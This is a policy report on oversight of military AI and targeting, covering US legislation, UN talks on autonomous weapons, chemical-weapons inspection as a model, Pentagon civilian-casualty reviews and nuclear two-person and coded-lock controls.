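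This secrecy has a serious security justification. If the department published an incident report revealing that its detection model confuses covered fuel trucks with rocket launchers, an enemy could park fuel trucks in empty fields to attract bombs, or disguise launchers as something the model tends to ignore. Target files also reveal which radios US forces can intercept and how often satellites pass overhead. An enemy could even use the age of the map in the port-town file to estimate how long a new building is likely to go unnoticed.

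The argument is weaker for totals. An enemy would learn little useful from being told, for example, that the test office had reviewed twelve systems in the past year and refused two. The argument also doesn't justify keeping records from outsiders with security clearances, such as GAO auditors, who already handle classified material. None of the reporting provisions in the table gives the GAO a role. Section 1537 of the Senate draft would also repeal a requirement for the GAO to review missile-defence acquisition programmes, where weapons already act with little time for human judgment.

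### Who checks a strike, and what follows a breach

Of the four parts of an audit regime, the bills are strongest on duties and records. They are weaker on checking, because the test director examines weapons, not strikes. The Schiff, Kelly and Gillibrand bills all call for records good enough for a later review, but none requires anyone to conduct one. They don't set a deadline or a share of strikes to examine, and they don't bar the unit's own superiors from conducting the review.

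The Kelly and Gillibrand bills enforce their checks before deployment by barring the department from using a system without a certificate or a senior official's approval. But neither bill penalizes a unit that keeps no log of a strike once the system is in use.

Schiff's bill has the toughest sanction. About a year after enactment, the secretary would have to tell Congress whether each system in use complied with the rules on design, records, testing and prohibited uses. He would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system he couldn't confirm was compliant. If the department applied this strictly, it could have to stop using a targeting tool during a war because the tool lacked proper records.

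But the same paragraph requires a plan for fixing the system, including any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime. A department that wanted to keep using the system would rely on that phrase. The secretary would also judge his own department's compliance, and the bill doesn't require anyone outside the department to check his judgment. In the port town, the department could therefore hold a complete record of the five-year-old map that only the commander's own superiors had looked at.

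## UN talks on autonomous weapons and the inspection of chemical plants

The bills before Congress could at most help Americans check on their own military, and checking another country's weapons takes a treaty. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and its inspectors regularly enter privately owned factories, so its record is useful for designing a treaty that covers AI vendors.

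### The text agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block the text. It met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later preparatory meeting. It officially finished on 4 September.

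The drafts had two tiers, one prohibiting some weapons and one regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, endorsed July's version as a basis for a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a ban on using autonomous weapons if their users can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under conditions that included human judgment and control, and tests in realistic and varied settings.

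The final text keeps this outline, but its requirements are weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions design and development, and it refers only to the law of war instead of all international law. Brazil complained at the preparatory meeting that the text also fails to recognize the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

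The text affirms that states need control and human judgment to comply with the law, and it lists some measures for exercising them. Italy's delegate said the control could be direct or indirect. The United States had wanted flexibility on this point, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. An operator who sets a munition's search area, time limit and target type before launch could probably claim to have exercised control under this wording, much as she could under Directive 3000.09.

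The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defined the weapons more precisely, as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last evening the chair read out how members understood the revised wording. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses individual objects within a category such as rocket launchers, but not if it attacks only a particular formation of vehicles that planners have picked out.

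The text would therefore cover the loitering munition sent to search around the port town, but not the bomb dropped on the yard. It would also exclude the detection and ranking software, because it covers only weapons.

### What happened to the wording on records

The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would presumably have let someone reconstruct afterwards what a weapon had detected and why it attacked. The final text contains none of these terms. Some delegations had objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. On 3 September, the chair told delegates that he had tried to save what seems to be the same passage by adding explanations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Brazil later pointed out that traceability had been in every earlier version.

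Türkiye went further and stated on the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Its statement doesn't bind other states, but it shows how a government might respond to a future inspector.

France and the United States told the preparatory meeting that the experts had not settled how to review modified weapons. This is a large omission for software. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their legal duties, and India wanted something similar. These exchanges might reveal differences between national rules, but each government would choose what to disclose.

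### What the governments and the Red Cross want

The ICRC wants two rules that the September text lacks. The first would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine how a machine could reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missile launchers, because other objects can stop being military targets. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to attack the bus may hit it when schoolchildren are on board.

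By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand said the experts had talked for long enough. Brazil wants a new binding protocol to the CCW.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to choose how. It also thinks they could reduce the harm war does to civilians. The United States was less firmly opposed. It wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and in early October it proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de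 regular los "robots asesinos"*.

India warned against stigmatizing the technology and asked others to remember that countries face different threats. It opposes parallel talks elsewhere. China's public position leaves it the most freedom to act, because it says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" but hasn't said what those conditions are. A French researcher quoted that phrase to Excélsior.

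Singapore made the best case for patience. Its delegate said a binding treaty would be the gold standard but would hardly work if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. Treaty supporters can reply that states banned cluster munitions in 2008 without the major powers. That ban has changed what many armies buy, but a treaty that Russia hadn't signed would do little to protect a country facing Russian autonomous drones.

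### The vote in October and the conference in November

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The full Assembly adopted the previous year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025. As of 4 December 2026, no final vote on the 2026 text is publicly known. Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

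The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. On 21 November, delegates agreed to give an expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

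Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so members settled for another verb, which English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate". The conference's president explained the substitution in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In practice the group can still draft a treaty under another name. The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle, because it lets any member refuse again in 2028.

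Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that diplomats involved in the talks accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but credited the American delegates with looking for a compromise. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the campaigner Beatrice Fihn describing the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

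### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Some governments have also made promises outside any treaty that cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. Under the declaration, militaries should use methods and data that their own defence personnel can audit, wording close to that of Directive 3000.09. The declaration does not provide for outside checks on compliance or penalties for violations.

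A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

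The General Assembly took up the broader subject of military AI in December 2025, when 167 states voted for informal exchanges on it in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack and one that doesn't may have identical hardware. Suppose a drone sends a picture to an operator and attacks only after she presses a button. An engineer can change the software so that five seconds without a response counts as approval, or so that the drone attacks without requesting approval. Satellites can count the drones on an airfield but can't detect which software each one runs, and a video of the strike won't show whether anyone pressed the button.

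Because the CCW chair's definition emphasizes capability, it arguably covers a drone whose autonomous mode is installed but switched off. It doesn't clearly cover a drone that would need a ten-minute update first. A very broad reading would cover almost any armed drone with a good camera and processor, while a narrow one would let a state stay outside the rules until it installed the update just before a war.

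The risk of jamming also gives states a military reason to keep the autonomous mode available.

### How inspectors reach private chemical plants

Chemical weapons pose a similar problem, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if it appears on no list. The ban therefore covers chlorine in a barrel bomb, although waterworks can legally use the same chemical.

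The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, and Article VII requires each one to pass criminal laws that bind the people and companies on its territory. In the United States, chemical firms report to the Commerce Department, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW watches a plant. Schedule 1 covers sarin, mustard gas and similar agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. For more common chemicals, the rules depend on how much a plant handles in a year:

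| Chemicals | Plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol (used in inks and mustard gas) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene (used in plastics) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

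Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment. They look for Schedule 1 chemicals that shouldn't be there and can take samples. They can also check quantities, so if a plant bought 100 tonnes of an ingredient and its products account for only 80, the manager has to explain where the other 20 went.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW budgeted for 241 industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 21 years, although they visit the riskier plants much more often. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year for the two lower-risk classes in the table combined, however large its industry. The system can discourage a company from diverting chemicals at a declared plant, but inspectors would probably miss a small secret laboratory.

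The OPCW has a stronger record on the weapons that governments declared. Its inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023.

### Managed access to trade secrets

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would pass their formulas to competitors. Negotiators responded with "managed access", which the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets out in most detail for inspections where violations are suspected. The inspected country may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and restrict which inspectors enter certain rooms. It may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a chemical listed in the treaty's schedules, so inspectors can check for sarin without learning the formula of a new pesticide. If the country denies inspectors access to an area, it must make every reasonable effort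 to show by other means that it is complying.

Inspectors can also choose a given number of buildings at random. A plant manager who doesn't know which ten of 100 buildings the inspectors will enter can't safely hide production in any of them.

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Congress would probably demand the same protections in any treaty on military software.

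### Challenge inspections and the response to Syria

If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of violating the treaty, it can ask for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. States also have quieter options, such as asking for an explanation. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

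Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but chemical attacks continued. OPCW investigators later concluded from samples, munitions and witness accounts that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. However, the treaty gave them no means to stop further attacks.

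In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, and it came three years after Douma. The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia could have blocked even this penalty.

Inspectors got much better access only after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to Syria's chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

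### What could carry over to software

The chemical treaty's legal structure would be the easiest part to apply to military AI. A treaty could require each government to make its vendors declare the military systems they sell, including which ones can select targets, and to punish false declarations. Like the chemical treaty, it could ban a use and keep a separate list of products for closer inspection, so that the ban would still cover new software nobody had listed. Permanent inspectors could make routine visits without any government having to make an accusation.

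Managed access would only partly suit inspections of autonomous weapons. It lets a chemical plant log off its computers and turn off its data displays. Inspectors can still find evidence in the plant's pipes, but the evidence in a drone factory may be entirely in its computers.

Inspectors could still test behaviour without reading the code. They might put a drone in front of a dummy launcher, withhold the operator's approval and see whether the drone attacks. The test would give a yes-or-no result, as restricted analysis of a chemical sample does. It would have to include a jammed radio link, because that is when an autonomous mode is most likely to take over. A pass would apply only to the conditions the inspectors tried and the software installed that day.

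To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. They could then return and check a random sample of drones. If 20 of a base's 400 drones ran forbidden software, checking 20 drones would find at least one of them about 65 percent of the time, and checking 60 would find one about 96 percent of the time.

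These percentages hold only if the base can't change the software before the inspectors arrive. In a challenge inspection, a government gets at least 12 hours' notice and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside. Five days is a short time to dismantle and clean a nerve-agent plant, especially while inspectors watch the exits, but a technician could restore a drone's approved software in a morning and reinstall the other version after the team left. The drone would need tamper-resistant hardware that recorded every change, and the inspectors would have to trust that hardware even though the inspected country had probably built it.

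The tonnage thresholds used for chemical plants can't be applied to AI models, because a vendor can copy a model to 10,000 drones as easily as to one. Governments could count airframes and warheads instead, but those totals wouldn't show which weapons were autonomous. Chemical inspectors also compare quantities, and auditors within a single country could do something closer to that. They could compare the number of munitions a unit released with the number of strikes its commanders had approved, and ask about any difference. A military might open those records to its own country's auditors, but it would be very unlikely to show them to a rival.

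## How the US military reviews civilian deaths from its strikes

When someone reports that a US military strike killed or injured civilians, the command responsible is supposed to find out whether it did, and the Defense Department sends Congress a total of civilian deaths and injuries every year. These reviews are the closest thing the United States has to a targeting audit, but they mainly determine whether civilians were hurt, while an audit would check whether the decision to strike followed the rules. A careless strike on a building that happened to be empty would therefore not trigger a review.

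### From an allegation to a finding

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets out the current procedure for its commands. Suppose the "launcher" in the port town was a bus, the bomb killed two mechanics, and the sister of one reports it through the command's website. Her message goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, whose staff collect such reports from troops, aid groups, the news and social media. The cell needs a date, time, place and some sign that US forces may have been responsible. If she writes only "last week, near the harbour", the staff should ask her for more detail where possible.

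Reviewers then compare her report with the command's own list of operations, allowing for some error in time and place. If they can't find a matching US strike, they may recommend closing the case. The sister's chances therefore depend on how well the unit kept its log, since one mistyped digit in the coordinates may make the bomb appear to have fallen in the next town.

If a strike does match, staff doing the full assessment decide whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The written standard is low. They should conclude that it did if they have reason to believe so and no stronger reason to believe otherwise, and they don't need to examine imagery first. The sister's account, two death certificates and a strike at the right hour should be enough, unless, for example, drone video shows the mechanics loading rockets.

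Nobody directly involved in the strike may carry out the review. But the commander whose forces conducted the strike, or someone the commander chooses, approves the result and can send it back for more work. The instruction lets each command set its own deadlines but requires it to reopen a case or start an investigation if new information could change the result.

### Investigation, discipline and payment

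A commander can also order an investigation, in which an appointed officer looks into possible misconduct or questions the assessment left open. If the cell finds credible information that someone may have broken the law of war, it must report the incident up the chain of command, and evidence of a crime goes to criminal investigators. A finding that civilians died does not by itself mean anyone did wrong.

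These reviews sometimes lead to discipline. In October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges.

Commanders may also offer a family condolences, medical care or an *ex gratia* payment, which is not an admission of legal liability. Congress has authorized up to $3 million a year for these payments. *Minimizing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Greenberg, 2024) reports that participants at a 2024 meeting of officers, officials and lawyers said the military's bureaucracy makes the money hard to release even when it is available.

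The last step is the yearly report. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen in April. A year earlier, the Pentagon had counted two killed and two injured, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The unit involved in the Yemen strikes interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites because the area was contested. Officials decided payments were not appropriate in any of the three cases, and the report gives no reason.

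The report is inconsistent about an attack near Saada on 28 April 2025. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below swaps the two figures. The yearly total matches the table. Houthi authorities gave the press the same figures as the table after the strike, so Centcom may have adopted their count. That count could well be right, but Centcom had little means of checking it.

### The Kabul drone strike

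The best-documented failure of this system happened on 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours, believing its driver was helping the local branch of Islamic State prepare another attack. The crew then fired a missile at the car in a family's courtyard.

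Centcom announced that it had removed an imminent threat to the airport. It said "significant secondary explosions" showed that the car had been carrying explosives, but that it was looking into possible civilian deaths. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

On 10 September the New York Times published a different account, based on visits to the courtyard, interviews and security-camera footage from the driver's office. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The heavy containers that he and his colleagues had loaded into the car probably held water for his family. The reporters found no damage from a second explosion. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Centcom, acknowledged that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and called it a mistake.

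The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike from outside Centcom. In November he reported that nobody had broken the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The drone's video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' conclusions.

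In December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one. The department offered the family condolence payments and help leaving the country.

According to records the Times later obtained through a lawsuit, analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. The military's own staff had therefore caught much of the mistake on the first day, but its initial public justification for the strike stood until reporters disproved it. The strike was also unusually easy to check because there were foreign journalists in Kabul and cameras at Ahmadi's office, both of which a village in eastern Syria would have lacked.

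### What investigators found on the ground

In *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to measure how often the official count misses deaths. They visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed witnesses and local officials, and gave the coordinates to the US-led coalition to check against its logs. In the three areas they surveyed fully, one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's figures implied one in 157, a rate about 31 times lower. The three areas were inhabited, and many other bombs fell on empty ground, so the same ratio can't be assumed to hold for the whole war. Still, sampling error alone can't explain a gap this large.

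Khan then sued for the military's assessments, and in December 2021 the Times began publishing more than 1,300 of them, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to early 2018. The military had judged 216 of 1,311 reports credible, about one in six. Its investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

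Khan also visited about 100 sites. Mistaken identity was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents there, but those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Mistaken identity would be the more worrying category for AI-assisted targeting, because an accurate bomb can still hit a family's house if the house is mislabeled as a target.

In January 2022, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a review that Congress had ordered. RAND had better access to officials and reached compatible conclusions. It found that units' checks after a strike were poor at detecting civilian harm, and that commands demanded more proof in practice than their stated standard required.

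Airwars, a British monitoring group, collects local news, social-media posts and lists of victims, and grades each claim by the number and quality of its sources. It estimates that coalition strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria probably killed between about 8,200 and 13,200 civilians, while the coalition has acknowledged about 1,400. Airwars rarely visits the sites either, and some of its local sources lived under Islamic State, so its lower figure is uncertain. But if half the deaths in that figure were wrongly counted, the remaining 4,100 or so would still be almost three times the coalition's total.

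The gap between independent and official counts of civilian deaths looks smaller for Yemen in 2025. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) puts Airwars' count at at least 224 and the official count at 153. Centcom was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026, which could narrow the gap.

### Why official counts run low

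One cause is that the command that carried out the strike also judges the result. Even an honest officer who spent a week building the case that a house was a bomb factory will tend to see one in the video afterwards, and a colleague from the next office may defer to her. The 2023 instruction keeps the first officer out of the review but leaves the decision with a commander who may have to defend the strike in public.

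The US military reviews a strike for civilian deaths only after someone complains or a soldier notices a possible problem. Families may not know which country bombed them, and if a strike kills a whole household, there may be nobody left to file a complaint. The Intercept reports that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of deaths from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it learned that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way of receiving it. Amnesty International USA has accused the Pentagon of rejecting most claims without investigating them.

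A 2021 evaluation found that Centcom had followed its procedures for choosing and striking targets, but that its reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). Because its files were incomplete, Centcom couldn't show whether its units had followed the policy on civilian casualties. The Inspector General also found that the military still had no minimum standard for these reviews, such as a list of questions that every reviewer must answer.

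The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The department excludes people who, in its view, lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Southern Command reported no civilian casualties for 2025, the year it began bombing boats that it said were carrying drugs. By July 2026 those strikes had killed more than 220 people, according to The Intercept, which calls the victims civilians. In the port town, an analyst who had labelled the bus a launcher might also label the two mechanics its crew, and their deaths would then not be counted as civilian.

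The military corrects some errors, but slowly. The first official report for 2018 counted 42 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria that year, according to Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018*. The report published in 2026 adds eight more, from a single operation in Iraq in January 2018. It also adds a teenage boy to the two people whom US Africa Command had already admitted killing in a strike in Somalia that April. The command reopened the case after outside groups sent new information, then re-examined the old video with new methods and interviewed more people. A good review was still possible years later because somebody had kept the footage.

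### Wartime access and hindsight

Officers have a fair answer to some of these criticisms. Nobody can send an investigator to a port that the Houthis hold, and a site visit behind enemy lines could get more people killed. The military also has evidence that outsiders lack, such as intercepted calls and hours of drone video. Outside counts may also be wrong, since an armed group can pressure witnesses or invent victims. *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Finkelstein and Kittrie, 2025) reports that a review ordered by Defense Secretary James Mattis in 2017 found that the reported levels of harm did not match the real toll, but that the real toll was higher than the United States had recognized.

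Lack of access is a weaker excuse for not interviewing people, because many survivors have telephones, and Khan and Gopal worked in towns that Iraqi forces had retaken, where the coalition could have sent its own staff. Yet in November 2024 Centcom was presenting its first interview under the new civilian-harm programme with a person harmed in a US operation as a case study for other commands, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

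The military's other objection is that reviewers have hindsight. A reviewer who knows that a child died will search the video for a child, while the crew was searching for a bomber. The legal test is what a commander could reasonably have known, so this is a good reason for caution about blame, but it has no bearing on how many people died.

The scale of a major war poses a harder problem for these reviews. Participants at Greenberg's meeting pointed out that staff have more time to study a target in counterterrorism than they would in a war against a major power. Some also worried that restraint would make the military less effective. A study commissioned by the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre found that commands in such a war may have to estimate harm across a whole area instead of incident by incident. An estimate for a city could give a sound death toll, but an auditor couldn't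 learn from it which officer approved which target or on what evidence.

### The 2022 action plan and the cuts since 2025

In January 2022, a month after the Times began publishing the files, Austin ordered a plan to fix these problems. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* created the assessment cells. It also created teams to study the civilian surroundings of a target and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets before a strike. Congress put a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to train staff and keep the data. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2024) reported that the department had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions by October 2024.

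The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete by February 2025. Slow hiring and weak leadership had already caused delays, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for each action. Then the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or shrinking the centre. Hegseth never announced a decision, but offices began to dismantle the programme. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline.

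The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by September. Centcom had only one civilian-harm specialist left. The Army stopped paying for a database meant to give every command one standard way to record incidents. The inspector general describes the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but also says testers had found it unusable. It might therefore have been late even with continued funding.

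In fiscal year 2025, the centre still trained 212 people before the staff cuts, and it developed a layer of information about civilians for the Maven Smart System. In an Army exercise, its prototype AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent. Tools like this could help planners avoid hitting a school, but they don't replace the people who investigate why a school was hit.

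Admiral Cooper told senators in May 2026 that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war with Iran. That investigation concerned the school at Minab. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. If 300 of them needed a review and each took one person five working days, Centcom's remaining specialist would need about six years. Officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026) in August expected a backlog of several years, and one said the specialist still hadn't finished with Yemen. According to The Intercept (2026), Cooper has also said that the United States has no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, a task the abandoned database could have helped with.

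Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have the centre and a civilian-casualty policy, and to comply with that policy. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law on the centre. Army Times (2026) reported that a year later a House member told the Army, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

The inspector general was more cautious, finding that the department "may not comply", and recommended a plan to make sure that it did. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that no plan was needed because the department had named the senior official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also make sure that commands follow the policy, and left the recommendation open, but has no legal power to impose it.

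Finkelstein and Kittrie have tried to save the programme with an argument Hegseth might accept. They write that much of the civilian harm US forces cause comes from hitting the wrong target, which also wastes a munition and leaves the enemy unharmed. They would keep the centre but focus it on accuracy and on enemies who use civilians as shields. Colby told the inspector general that the department would finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by 31 December 2026. The Army has already proposed scrapping the 2023 instruction, which contains the whole procedure for reviewing a strike.

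## Human control and inspection of US nuclear weapons

The Pentagon reviews a conventional strike mainly when someone reports that it hurt civilians. With nuclear weapons, it acts before any harm occurs by screening the people who work with them, locking many of the weapons and inspecting units in peacetime. A unit that fails an inspection can lose permission to do nuclear work. This system is more than sixty years old and much stricter than anything in conventional targeting, but the military still lost track of six warheads for a day and a half in 2007.

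### The two-person rule and personnel screening

Nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, calls this two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. Both people must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Under the US Air Force version, a violation occurs as soon as one person alone in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person never touches it.

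Both must also pass a screening programme. Before they start, officials interview them and check their security clearance, medical fitness, personnel file and qualifications. Supervisors then keep evaluating them and can take them off nuclear duties if doubts arise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the current instruction, also bars staff with access to secret information on how to bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could reach one.

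These procedures work only if people follow them. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an entry in an online reference work, explains that a launch requires two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

### How the coded locks came about

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the correct code. It grew out of a visit by members of Congress to NATO bases in late 1960. The law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons in Europe. But in a secret session recorded by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that allied forces had practically taken over some of them, leaving "just a token custody" to the Americans. He worried about sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist advising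 the committee, suggested an electronic lock.

The National Security Archive notes that President Kennedy halted shipments of weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo on what the locks could do. Both documents are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner thought the locks would probably give decisive protection against a single disturbed person, and he expected them to deter troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis. They couldn't fully protect a weapon that an organized group had seized, because the group would have time to work around the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

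The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, leaving American troops with weapons they couldn't use. "We can be disarmed in effect," their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the committee. Supporters of autonomous weapons now make a similar argument about jamming. Wiesner's memo partly answered Lemnitzer's objection. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. But once that officer had the code, the weapon was no better protected than before.

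So a lock's strictness depends on the rules about who holds the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. The Pentagon had certainly been slower to act on locks for Minuteman. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on them until a feasibility study was ready.

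| Control | Enforced by | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule at a weapon | Procedure | Both people skip the same check |
| Personnel screening | Procedure | A trustworthy person makes a mistake |
| Launch keys set far apart | Hardware | Two people act together |
| Permissive action link | Hardware, plus rules on who holds the code | Someone with the code misuses it |
| Arming signal that a person must enter | Hardware | The person enters it on a bad order |

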